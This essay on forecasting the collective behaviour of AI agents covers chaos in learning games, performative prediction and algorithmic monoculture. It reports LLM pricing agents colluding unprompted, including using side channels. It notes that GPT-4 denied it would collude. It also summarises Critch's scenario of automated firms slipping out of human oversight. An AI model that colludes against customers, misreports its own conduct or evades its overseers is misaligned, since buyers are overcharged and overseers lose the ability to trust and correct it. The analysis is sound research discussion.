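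The agents wrote down their plans, and those given the first prompt wrote with more concern about price wars. Because a model's stated reasons do not always explain its behavior, Fish and colleagues tested whether the plans affected prices. They reset sessions to an earlier point and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Plans to undercut lowered prices slightly, by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup.

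The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main findings hold for GPT-5.2 as well as the older GPT-4, for firms that use different pricing agents, and for markets with random noise. Agents can also collude without fixing prices directly. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of each of several goods to sell and divided the markets between them. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which agents with other ways to communicate used them to collude. By September 2026, some researchers had begun studying how to prevent collusion, as in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026).

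### Reasons to doubt the laboratory

The most common objection to the Q-learning results is that the programs learn too slowly to matter. At the midpoint of their settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which would take 97 years if a firm changed its price every hour. The researchers reply that prices began to rise much earlier, but they leave the question of time scale open. Language models largely avoid this problem because they are already trained, and they reached high prices within 300 periods.

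Critics also doubt that firms would choose programs that rivals can exploit. Calvano and colleagues found little room to exploit their programs once trained, but did not study the training phase. *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing* (Singh and Srinivasan, 2023) shows that a seller facing a learning program often earns more with a simple rule, such as undercutting the lowest price, than with a learning program of its own. Markets where every firm uses Q-learning may therefore be rare. Prices could still be high, but a forecaster has to work out which software profit-seeking firms would choose before predicting what it would do.

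The remaining objection is that the simulated markets are too simple. They had a handful of firms, no new products and customers who responded to prices by a fixed formula. Fish and colleagues accept this limitation, but also note that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has risen more than tenfold since 2010. This suggests that firms find such tools practical, though it is not evidence of whether the tools collude. The German study is the best answer to the objection because its customers and competitors were real. There is strong evidence that pricing programs can keep prices high without being instructed to, but little evidence on how often they do so in practice.

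### Collusion without intent in competition law

Competition law has trouble with this kind of outcome. Calvano and colleagues note that antitrust policy typically targets explicit agreements among competitors, and two programs that have each learned to respond to a price cut with their own have made no such agreement. The economist Timo Klein, quoted by Fish and colleagues, warned in 2020 that such cases may be very hard to prosecute because the firms may not know what strategy their software has learned.

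Rivals may instead use the same outside supplier's pricing tool. Cornerstone Research's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and Antitrust* (2024) describes how this may, under certain conditions, amount to a "hub and spoke" arrangement, in which competitors coordinate through a common partner. The authorities can then look for evidence in the firms' dealings with the supplier, a source they lack when each firm runs its own agent.

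American officials have begun to hold firms more responsible for understanding their pricing software. In May 2026, Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, said that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. "'The model did it' is not compliance," he added. His remarks do not make an unintended high price illegal.

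Asking a model how it will behave is not enough to predict the outcome of using it. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered that it would not. Several honest merchants could get the same answer, adopt the model and end up overcharging their customers. Publishing more about the software could help outsiders foresee this, but one law firm has advised clients to keep their pricing algorithms secret, partly because a regulator might treat disclosure as a signal to competitors.

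### What a forecaster who knew only the goal would have predicted

A forecaster who knew only that every firm in these studies wanted profit, and who worked out the equilibrium of a single period, would have predicted competitive prices and been wrong about most of the experiments. With the theory of repeated pricing, the same forecaster would have predicted prices anywhere between the competitive and monopoly levels, with less collusion as the number of firms grew. This pattern prediction would have done fairly well, although some of GPT-4's prices under the first prompt were above the monopoly level, where raising the price further only loses money for both firms.

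The forecaster would have needed to know what the programs remembered, how they learned, or how their instructions were worded to narrow the range, and none of these can be inferred from the profit motive. Such details would hardly have mattered in Braess's network, because the quickest route for drivers who could read a map was the same whatever the others did. A pricing agent's best choice depends on how its rival will respond later, so a forecaster needs to know that too.

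## Limits on prediction that better knowledge does not remove

In the pricing experiments, the forecaster lacked facts that somebody could have supplied. But a forecast can fail even if the forecaster knows every agent's goal and exact response rule and has measured the starting conditions very closely. Small measurement errors may grow too fast, the calculation may take too long, running the system may be the only way to get the answer, or publishing the forecast may change the outcome.

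### Rock-paper-scissors without end

In mathematics, a system is chaotic if two almost identical starting points lead to completely different paths, even when nothing happens by chance. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found chaos in rock-paper-scissors. Each of two simulated players used the three moves with certain frequencies, and gradually raised the frequency of any move that did better than the player's average. If *x*ᵢ is how often the first player uses move *i*, then

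d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ[(*Ay*)ᵢ − *x*·*Ay*].

*y* stands for the second player's frequencies and *A* for the first player's payoffs. The term (*Ay*)ᵢ is move *i*'s average payoff against the second player, and *x*·*Ay* is the first player's overall payoff. The second player learns in the same way.

The only equilibrium is for both players to use each move a third of the time, but the simulated players never approached it. When ties were worth nothing, the frequencies of their moves went round in regular loops. When a tie gave one player half a point at the other's expense, some starting points still led to regular loops and others led to chaos. In one series of runs, the first player began with 50 percent rock, and the path was chaotic with 4 percent paper but regular with 5 percent. Regular and chaotic starting points are so finely mixed that, according to Sato and colleagues, nobody can predict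 which kind an arbitrary starting point will be.

Sato and colleagues conjecture that cleverer players might reach the equilibrium by reasoning, but might equally end up in chaos. They argue that regular loops should not survive between two good learners, because a player who can extrapolate will exploit an opponent whose play follows one. Experiments with people have turned out differently. In Frey and Goldstone's *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning* (2013), groups played a game related to rock-paper-scissors that rewards thinking exactly one step ahead of the others. Their play followed stable cycles rather than settling or becoming chaotic.

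### How far ahead a forecast can reach

In a chaotic system, an initial error δ grows to roughly δ*e*^(λ*t*) after a time *t*, where λ is the rate at which errors grow. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δ*e*^(λ*T*) equal to Δ and solving for *T* gives the forecast's horizon:

*T* ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Suppose λ is 0.5 per round and the forecaster can tolerate an error of 0.1. With an initial error of 10⁻³, the horizon is 2 × ln 100, or about 9 rounds. With an initial error of 10⁻⁶, it is 2 × ln 100,000, or about 23 rounds. Making the initial measurement a thousand times more accurate therefore extends the forecast by only about 14 rounds. A forecast of 100 rounds would need an initial error of about 2 × 10⁻²³, which is finer than ordinary computer arithmetic can resolve.

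The horizon can also be quite long. The fastest error growth that Sato and colleagues measured was about 0.06 per unit of time, which would give a forecaster with an initial error of 10⁻³ about 75 units. So before dismissing a forecast about a chaotic system, one has to know λ.

Software differs from the weather here because a program stores its starting numbers exactly. If a group of agents used no randomness and had no contact with the outside world, an exact copy would follow the original indefinitely, even if the system were chaotic. Deployed agents rarely meet these conditions. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, customers and deliveries vary, and rivals keep their settings private. In a chaotic system, any small difference from these sources would eventually make the copy diverge from the original.

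### More moves and more players

Rock-paper-scissors has only three moves, while a trader may choose among thousands of assets. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, gave two simulated players 50 moves each and drew the payoffs at random. The players kept a score *Q* for every move and updated it after each step:

new *Q* = (1 − α)*Q* + the move's average payoff against the opponent's current play.

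The players then chose each move with a probability proportional to *e*^(β*Q*). A higher α makes a player forget faster, and a higher β makes the player favour high-scoring moves more strongly. Some pairs of players settled, some cycled and some became chaotic. In the most extreme case, the probability of a move could stay as low as 10⁻⁷² for a long time and then suddenly become high. The players' payoffs alternated between calm periods and bursts of large swings, much as prices do in financial markets.

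A forecaster could have predicted which of these behaviours was likely, because it depended mainly on how far the players' payoffs conflicted and on the ratio α/β, which is high when players forget quickly. Learning tended to settle when players had short memories and one's gain was nearly always the other's loss, and tended not to when they had long memories and unrelated payoffs. Galla and Farmer conclude that someone who knows both quantities can estimate in advance whether learning will settle. This is a pattern prediction, and it is possible even in games where point forecasts fail.

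Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the calculation to *p* players. When payoffs are unrelated and there are very many moves, learning settles reliably only if α/β, suitably rescaled, is above

√[*e*(*p* − 1)].

This threshold is ten times as high for 101 players as for two. The threshold for many players is about the same when their payoffs conflict, so large groups of competitors would settle only if they forgot very quickly. When payoffs rise and fall together, long memories lead to several possible resting points instead of chaos, and the starting conditions determine which one the players reach.

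It is hard to tell how often this happens in real markets. Random payoffs lack the structure that makes some large games simple, such as the road network in which thousands of drivers all had the same best route. The simulations had at most five players with four moves each, because a game with ten players and ten moves needs a table of 100 billion payoffs. All the players also used one family of learning rules. None of these studies tested language models, and most groups of language models in the naming game did settle. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* gives an example in which agents settle if they learn slowly but become unstable or chaotic if they learn faster. A developer might well speed up an agent's learning without expecting it to cause instability.

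Chaos rules out point forecasts beyond the prediction horizon, but long-run averages may still be predictable. In the zero-sum version of rock-paper-scissors, each player's average payoff is the same on every path as it would be at equilibrium, although the payoff at any given moment can be much higher or lower. A forecaster can also estimate the probability of each outcome by running the model from many slightly different starting points and counting how often that outcome occurs, as meteorologists do.

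### Equilibria that nobody can find quickly

In 1951, John Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and moves has an equilibrium, provided that players may choose among their moves at random. His proof does not show how to find one. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2005) showed that finding an equilibrium in games with four or more players is PPAD-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. Later work extended the result to two players.

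Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, explains that a combinatorial principle guarantees that every PPAD problem has a solution, and that the complete problems are among the hardest of them. The principle resembles a corridor with no branches. If the corridor has one end, it must have another, but its length can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so it may be far too long to walk. No known method avoids this growth for every game, as Daskalakis and colleagues note in the journal version of their paper, though nobody has proved that such a method is impossible.

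The difficulty affects the agents as well as the forecaster. A market of trading programs is a kind of computer, so if such markets always reached equilibrium quickly, anyone could solve these hard problems by simulating one. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore take their result as evidence that in some games, convergence to equilibrium takes prohibitively long. Even a forecaster who knew the equilibrium of such a game would be wrong to predict that the agents would reach it in a practical amount of time.

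But this result is about the worst cases. Many games are easy to solve, and the road network takes only a few lines of arithmetic. In the hard cases, a forecaster cannot make point forecasts by working out an equilibrium from the parties' goals, but can still measure how the agents respond and simulate them.

### Questions that no method can answer

In *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) studied a learning rule of the same kind as the one in the rock-paper-scissors study. They proved that with the right payoffs, it can imitate almost any smoothly changing system, as accurately and for as long as one likes. They constructed a game with 11 moves in which the learners' frequencies follow the Lorenz system, a well-known example of chaos. The learners' regret still fell to zero, so in the long run they did as well as the best single move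 would have done. A developer therefore could not tell from such an agent's excellent regret results what it did from day to day.

*No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) shows that in some games, no-regret learning can carry out any computation that a computer can. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. The paper constructs a game in which a program's stopping corresponds to the players' frequencies entering a particular region. A method that could always tell whether learners will ever reach a given region could therefore also tell whether any program will stop, so no such method can exist. There is also no general method for determining whether learners will ever get close to an equilibrium.

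Unlike chaos, this limit would remain even if a forecaster had perfect data and unlimited computing power. It applies even to some pattern predictions, such as "these agents will eventually settle". But so far it matters little in practice. The proof guarantees only that such a game exists with at most about 10¹⁷ moves, although Andrade and colleagues think that far fewer may be enough. The proof covers learning that changes continuously, and they leave open whether the same is true of the step-by-step learning that software uses. They also stress that particular games may not have this problem.

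The result also applies only to questions with no time limit. There may be no general method for deciding whether two pricing programs will ever collude, but running them for 300 periods will show whether they collude in that time.

### When the only way to know is to run it

Philosophers call outcomes of this kind weakly emergent. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) introduced this account, in which a large-scale property is weakly emergent if it follows from a system's starting state and rules but can be derived only by simulation. The same starting state and rules always produce the same property. The rice shortage, by contrast, can be predicted without simulation because it repeats every week, so the thousandth Monday is as easy to predict as the third.

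Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, developed a similar idea called computational irreducibility. To find the state of an irreducible system after a million steps, one has to work through about a million steps of computation. Wolfram suggested that this is why people find complex systems hard to understand.

Some philosophers object that an outcome "derivable only by simulation" may just be one for which we have not found a better method. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* attributes to Wilson the view that Bedau's concept can describe only the limits of our knowledge, not a feature of the system. This objection matters to forecasters because irreducibility is very hard to prove, and a system that looks irreducible may have a shortcut nobody has noticed.

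Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for shortcuts in Wolfram's favourite examples, the elementary cellular automata, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. Each automaton is a row of cells that hold 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some rules produce patterns that look random.

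Israeli and Goldenfeld used coarse-graining, which gives up detail for a simpler description. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and checked whether the blocks followed a rule of their own. Rule 146, for example, produces a seemingly random pattern. If one groups its cells in threes and writes 1 for a block only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow rule 128, under which a block stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. A run of blocks with value 1 therefore loses one block from each end every three steps of the original rule. Without calculating the fine pattern around the run, one can predict that 63 ones filling 21 blocks, with no other full blocks next to them, will be gone by step 33.

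Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse description for 240 of the 256 rules. They could not tell whether the other 16 have none or their search was too limited. Some of the 240 descriptions contain almost no information. The only rule that they knew to be provably irreducible was rule 110, and its coarse description amounts to saying that one pattern of five cells never appears after the start. Rule 146 has a much more useful description, but nobody had proved it irreducible.

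A room contains about 10²⁵ air molecules, and *Prediction* (2010) notes that the path of each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, yet a thermometer gives a steady reading. The mean-field calculation for large groups of language models was similar, since it tracked the share of agents with each memory and ignored which agents they were. Researchers have to find out case by case whether a given market has a useful coarse description.

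A forecaster can predict even an irreducible system by running a copy of it first. Suppose 20 agents each set a price once an hour, and a test copy needs one minute for each round. The copy completes a week of trading in 168 minutes. It takes as many steps as the real market but finishes more than six days earlier. If the agents' choices are partly random, the forecaster needs to run many copies, like Music Lab's repeated worlds. Irreducibility by itself therefore does not rule out any grade of forecast. It makes all of them require more computation, and it prevents forecasting only when a copy cannot run faster than the original or cannot start from the same conditions.

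### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can also affect the agents whose behaviour it predicts, which the discussion so far has left out. Merton's 1936 list included the self-defeating prophecy, and in 1948 he described the opposite, the self-fulfilling prophecy. In his example, a sound bank fails because depositors hear a rumour that it will fail and withdraw their money. Mathematical models can have the same effect. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites research by MacKenzie and Millo on the Black-Scholes-Merton model, which traders use to price options (contracts to buy or sell something later at a fixed price). They found that the model, named partly after Merton's son, "made itself true" by changing how traders behaved.

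In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a public forecast of human behaviour can be correct even when people react to it. Suppose an analyst publishes a forecast *F* of next week's rice price, and people's reactions make the actual price *R*(*F*). Suppose also that the price always stays between £1 and £3, and that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the actual price jump. The actual price then cannot be below a forecast of £1 or above a forecast of £3. The difference *R*(*F*) − *F* must therefore be zero for some forecast in that range, and that forecast is correct after everyone has reacted to it.

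To find this point directly, the analyst would have to know how people react to forecasts. Old data may not show this, because using a predictive model is itself an intervention, as *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) notes. The analyst could instead publish a forecast, see what happens, and use the result as the next forecast. Firms do something similar when they retrain models on data that earlier versions influenced.

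In 2020, Juan Perdomo and others gave a mathematical account of this process, which they named *performative prediction*. A model is performatively stable if it is still the best fit to the data that result from using it. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if

ε < γ/*L*.

Here ε is how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. Training minimises a measure of error called the loss. γ is how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point, and *L* is how strongly its slope depends on the data and the model. For a simple forecast scored by squared error, γ/*L* is 1, so the outcome must move by less than the forecast does.

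Suppose a forecast of £2 for rice leads to a price of £2, and every extra 10p in the forecast brings in enough additional rice to lower the price by 6p. A forecast of £2.50 then leads to a price of £1.70. If the analyst uses £1.70 as the next forecast, the price is £2.18, and if the analyst keeps forecasting the latest price, the forecasts get closer to £2. If the price fell by 12p for every extra 10p, each error would be larger than the last.

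Suppose two analysts each have the 6p effect, for a combined effect of 12p, and both publish last week's price as their new forecast. Either analyst alone would have reached the correct forecast, but together they drive the price further from it every week. Someone who had tested each system separately would again have expected no trouble. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of performative prediction, cites research on several forecasters acting at once, with results ranging from stability to chaos.

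Grunberg and Modigliani's argument also fails if people's reactions change abruptly. Suppose the warehouse orders an emergency delivery whenever the published chance of a shortage is 50 percent or more, and the delivery lowers the true chance from 80 percent to 10 percent. No published figure can then be correct, because the true chance is 80 percent if the figure is below 50 and 10 percent otherwise.

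The analyst can still be right on average by publishing 49 percent in four weeks out of seven and 51 percent in the other three. Shortages then occur in half of all weeks, because (4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.1)/7 = 0.5, which matches the forecasts of about 50 percent. These forecasts are calibrated but almost useless, because their Brier score is about 0.25, the same as always forecasting 50 percent. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved much more generally that accurate prediction is always possible, however the predictions influence events, but that the resulting predictions are often undesirable.

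When people react to a published forecast, abrupt reactions can therefore make an accurate forecast impossible, whether point or probabilistic, and strong reactions may make one hard to find. A private forecast that nobody acts on avoids this problem but helps no one. In the warehouse example, households would do best if the analyst announced a 51 percent chance of a shortage every week. The announcement would always be wrong, but the true chance would stay at 10 percent for as long as the warehouse kept believing it.

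## Outcomes that can be forecast without knowing intentions

Someone who doesn't know what the participants want can still forecast some collective outcomes. In the rice example, knowing that deliveries had no slack was enough to forecast that the stock would not recover. Economists have made much bolder claims of this kind about markets, and some AI researchers argue that competition will push AI systems in a predictable direction whoever builds them.

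### Travellers who choose their roads at random

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which one can predict that soon only the travellers on it will still be moving. If someone then moves the petrol to another road, the traffic will appear there instead, although no traveller has changed course.

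Alchian thought that markets select firms in much the same way. Profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones disappear, whatever their managers intended. Economists usually predicted a firm's behaviour by assuming that it maximised profit. Alchian objected that maximising profit is not a definite guide for a manager under uncertainty, since the choice with the higher average profit may also carry a greater risk of ruin. But he thought economists could still make most of their predictions without the assumption.

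He gave the example of a rise in wages. Suppose every businessman tells a survey that he does not adjust his workforce when wages go up. Firms that happen to use less labour will still have lower costs, and more of them will survive. With invented numbers, suppose that half of 100 firms employ four workers per machine and half employ two, for an average of three. After the rise, a tenth of the remaining labour-heavy firms close each year and the others all survive. Ten years later, about 17 labour-heavy firms are left and the average has fallen to about 2.5, even though no firm has changed its own ratio of workers to machines and every survey answer was true.

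This forecast describes the population of firms and does not identify which ones will close. It also depends on what people try. Alchian distinguished the chance that a type of firm appears from the chance that it then survives, and the method mostly helps forecast survival. A forecaster who knows that customers reward fast buying agents can expect fast agents to spread, but cannot tell whether anyone will build one that is both fast and careful. The winner only has to be better than its actual rivals, which may all be poor.

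The argument also gives a reason to be careful when explaining success. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. An observer who met only these pairs might credit the leaders with great skill.

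Alchian expected real managers to copy whatever seemed to have worked for others, rather than act at random. Such copying makes successful practices spread faster than survival alone would. AI may strengthen this effect, because a company can copy a successful agent exactly and run it the same day.

According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists admire Alchian's article for reviving their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit. Both readings are understandable, since firms that survive severe enough competition will look as though they had maximised profit. But when competition is weak, a firm with patient investors can lose money for years, and what its owners want may matter a great deal.

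### Traders that bid at random

Alchian's travellers were a thought experiment, but economists have since run a market with traders that had no plans. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that submitted random bids and offers. The programs traded in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices and a trade happens when a bid meets an offer. The researchers measured allocative efficiency, the share of the largest possible total gain that the traders achieved.

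When Gode and Sunder barred buyers and sellers who bid at random from trading at a loss, efficiency rose close to 100 percent. They concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence.

A small example shows why the constraint has such a large effect. Suppose three buyers value a good at £10, £8 and £4, and three sellers can supply it at a cost of £3, £5 and £9. They gain the most, £10 in total, if the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers, in either pairing. If everyone trades, the buyers receive goods worth £22 that cost the sellers £17, so the total gain is only £5. Under the constraint, the £9 seller can trade only with the £10 buyer, and only at a price between £9 and £10. Random bids and offers will rarely meet in such a narrow range, so the trades that would waste most of the gains seldom happen.

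A forecaster could therefore predict the total gain without knowing anything about the traders' plans. The forecast would leave out who trades with whom and how they split the gain, which is what each trader cares about most. The same approach would also not help with the pricing programs discussed earlier, because their market structure allows a wide range of prices.

It is also debatable whether the constraint against trading at a loss is part of the market's structure. Ordinary markets let buyers overpay, so a program that never trades at a loss already has something like a very simple purpose. The experiment is therefore better evidence that traders need very little purpose than that they need none. An AI agent with a badly written prompt might lack even that purpose and make trades that lose money.

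A forecaster also has to know the structure in detail. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the results and found that they depended crucially on a subtle, previously unnoticed assumption about the trading rules. A forecaster who knew only that the traders were in a double auction could have missed it too.

### The production web

Critch (2021) applies structural reasoning to the long-term future of AI in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever participants carry out its steps. Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is at the front.

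His main example is a story in which people die out although no single person or AI system causes it:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Competing firms turn it into software that advises managers, who find that it can run their staff directly.
2. Companies that do not use the software fall behind, so companies in nearly every industry automate more and more of their decisions.
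3. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade with one another and with robotic factories. Eventually this "production web" needs nothing from companies outside it. One member develops software that can improve the management software, and within a few years most of the companies have replaced all their human workers.
4. Banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without records to audit. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can prove harm in court. Even the companies' own boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content.
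5. People realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, but they now depend on the companies and cannot stop them.
6. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not, gradually run out.

Critch then changes who does what, but every version ends the same way. In one, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. In a much faster version, automated organisations bargain by email and are covering the Earth with factories in the second year.

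He attributes this to competitive pressure to produce, which he describes as a control loop. Whenever some part of the economy is slow because people run it, someone gains by automating it. He argues that by identifying such loops we can predict "certain features of the future", such as the replacement of people by machines, without knowing how they will come about. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, wrote as tkgilbert that roles and market structure, such as the presence of monopolies or unions, can explain such outcomes better than the conduct of particular firms.

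Critch makes a similar point about war. Suppose two countries each threaten to annihilate the other if attacked, and one country's warning system malfunctions. The result could be the same whether software launches the weapons or officers launch them on the software's advice. More reliable warning systems would reduce the danger, and so would a relationship in which neither side relied on such threats.

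The agreement among these stories is weak evidence because Critch wrote all of them to reach the same ending. They show that an outcome could occur even if many details changed, but not that it is likely. One reviewer objected that nearly all the scenarios assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can object to automation, so selection, in Alchian's terms, may be too weak to produce the result.

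In the discussion below the essay, Critch gave a probability of 10 percent or more to the related claim that, within this century, two or more cultures would keep reducing their control over their technology until humanity died out. Nobody could check the calibration of this forecast, because the event can happen only once.

### Whether loyal systems would prevent it

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the story depends on AI systems failing to do what their owners want. Shareholders want to stay alive and benefit from their companies, so an AI chief executive that was loyal to them would have no reason to pursue production for its own sake. If it saw disaster coming, it could warn the board and help people agree on how to avoid it. If food or oxygen ran short, loyal systems would work as hard to secure them as they did to build factories.

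Critch answered that loyalty is a matter of degree. In his scenario, each company's board meets regularly with its AI system to check that the system is still doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them, even after the system warns that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none can bring that about. Each company moves further from what its board originally wanted, even though its AI system has followed instructions.

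Christiano considers a system clearly misaligned if it keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they really want. His disagreement with Critch is partly about what "misaligned" means. If the systems in Critch's story count as misaligned, the story no longer shows that loyal systems could lead to disaster, but competition could still lead boards to accept disloyal ones.

The disagreement that matters for forecasting is about how much a company loses in competition by keeping its AI systems answerable to people. Christiano thinks the cost is tiny unless alignment itself turns out to be hard. He imagined an economy that reinvests 99 percent of its income and a group that reinvests only 95 percent. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, the group's share of it would have fallen by about half. Even this may be too pessimistic. If wealth grows at a rate proportional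 to the share reinvested, the group's wealth grows by a factor of

10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900,

so it keeps about 69 percent of its original share.

Critch expects oversight to slow growth much more than Christiano does, because people have to coordinate to preserve what they value and systems that ignore those values can move faster. If oversight reduces a company's annual growth by one percentage point, its size relative to its rivals will halve in about 70 years. If the reduction is 20 points, this will take roughly four years. Neither Critch nor Christiano offered a measurement of the reduction, and without one, knowing that competitive pressure exists does little to help forecast whether people will lose control.

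The losses from waiting for human approval will probably also vary between industries. A board that reviews a construction plan once a month may lose almost nothing, while a trading firm that waits may lose every trade. The first signs of Critch's process should therefore appear in the industries that lose the most from delay. This prediction is more useful than the ending of his story because people could check it much sooner.

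### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend this kind of argument from companies to governments and culture. They argue that these institutions have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people. Employers needed workers, states needed taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needed human authors and audiences. If AI systems fill these roles more cheaply, the institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI system seizes power and nobody wants this outcome. Changes in one area can also speed up changes in another, for example if companies that employ few people use their wealth to influence the law.

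Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue. A government that does not depend on taxes may feel less need to listen to its citizens. Political scientists disagree about how strong this effect is, and Norway, already a stable democracy when it found oil, is a well-known exception. The comparison makes the mechanism plausible, but Norway's case suggests that institutions set up beforehand can resist it.

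Christiano's objection applies here too, since people with loyal AI advisers would have help noticing and resisting their loss of influence. People whose labour nobody needs may also still have votes, property and legal rights. The reply is that these depend on institutions that could also change. That is possible, but if the reply to every safeguard is that it will erode, the argument becomes hard to test.

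Whether the theory could be proved wrong therefore depends on how it is stated. "People will gradually lose influence" has no date and allows for long periods in which people are rich and content, so ordinary good news would not count against it. A more testable version is that a government becomes less responsive to people as it draws less of its revenue from their work, unless someone deliberately builds a new safeguard. A researcher could test this by comparing countries or regions as they automate. If several of them came to depend mostly on AI for revenue and their citizens kept as much influence as before without any new safeguards, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

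The researcher would have to decide in advance how to measure influence and what counts as a new safeguard. Otherwise, a defender of the theory could explain any favourable case by pointing to some recent law. With those decisions made, the theory would yield a pattern prediction that could prove false.

### Ten copies of one screener

Forecasts about *monoculture*, in which many deployments rely on the same model, data or method and so err together, are easier to check. Suppose ten employers each use software to screen job applicants, and each program wrongly rejects 5 percent of good applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is

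0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³,

or about one in ten trillion. If the ten programs are exact copies that see the same information and always treat it the same way, the chance is 5 percent. Out of a million good applicants, about 50,000 would find every door closed.

Good applicants receive an average of half a wrongful rejection each, whether employers use independent programs or copies of one program. An employer that measured only its own error rate would see no difference. Independent programs spread the errors across more applicants, so nearly everyone has other chances, while copies concentrate all the errors on a minority.

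This matters even when the programs are not exact copies. Suppose all ten programs give the same verdict in a fifth of cases, chosen at random, and otherwise err independently. The chance that all ten wrongly reject someone is then about 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 percent. This is a fifth of the figure for exact copies, but about 100 billion times the figure for independent programs.

Shared software can do harm even without many identical rejections. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, they can make worse decisions overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the method each would otherwise have used.

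In an invented example, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, which contains one excellent applicant. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. The firms share a program that ranks her first 80 percent of the time and last otherwise. Each firm also has its own recruiter, who picks her out 60 percent of the time if she is still available.

| How the firms choose | Chance that someone hires her |
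|---|---|
| Both use the shared program | 80% |
| Both use their own recruiters | 84% |

Because both firms use the same program, they both miss her whenever it does. If each firm instead had its own recruiter, and each recruiter independently had a 40 percent chance of missing her, the chance that both would miss her is only 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4).

Neither firm can gain by returning to its recruiter while the other keeps using the program. When both use the program, each has a 40 percent chance of hiring the best candidate. A firm that switched back would have a 60 percent chance if it chose first and a 12 percent chance if it chose second, for an average of 36 percent. If both used recruiters, each would have a 42 percent chance, but a firm that then adopted the program would raise its own to 56 percent. Both firms therefore adopt the program and end up slightly worse off than if both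 had kept their recruiters, for the same reason that every driver takes the new road in Braess's network. This calculation assumes that each firm wants to hire the best candidate, but that aim is so ordinary that a forecaster learns almost nothing by asking about it.

### How alike different models are

Ten employers might try to avoid the problem by each buying from a different company. Whether this works depends on how often different language models make the same mistake. Elliot Kim and colleagues measured this across over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one collection of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree about 33 percent of the time.

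Models from the same company or with similar designs tended to share more errors. But larger and more accurate models also made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this trend continues, a buyer who picks the best model from each of several companies may get less variety than expected.

The 60 percent figure cannot be used directly in the screening calculation, because it measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and the calculation needs how often both are wrong. Some questions also have one especially tempting wrong answer, which would lead people to make the same mistake too. Still, the study is good evidence that it is unsafe to assume different models err independently. The direct way to measure the effect in a particular hiring market would be to give all the programs the same applications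 and count how many good applicants each combination of programs rejects.

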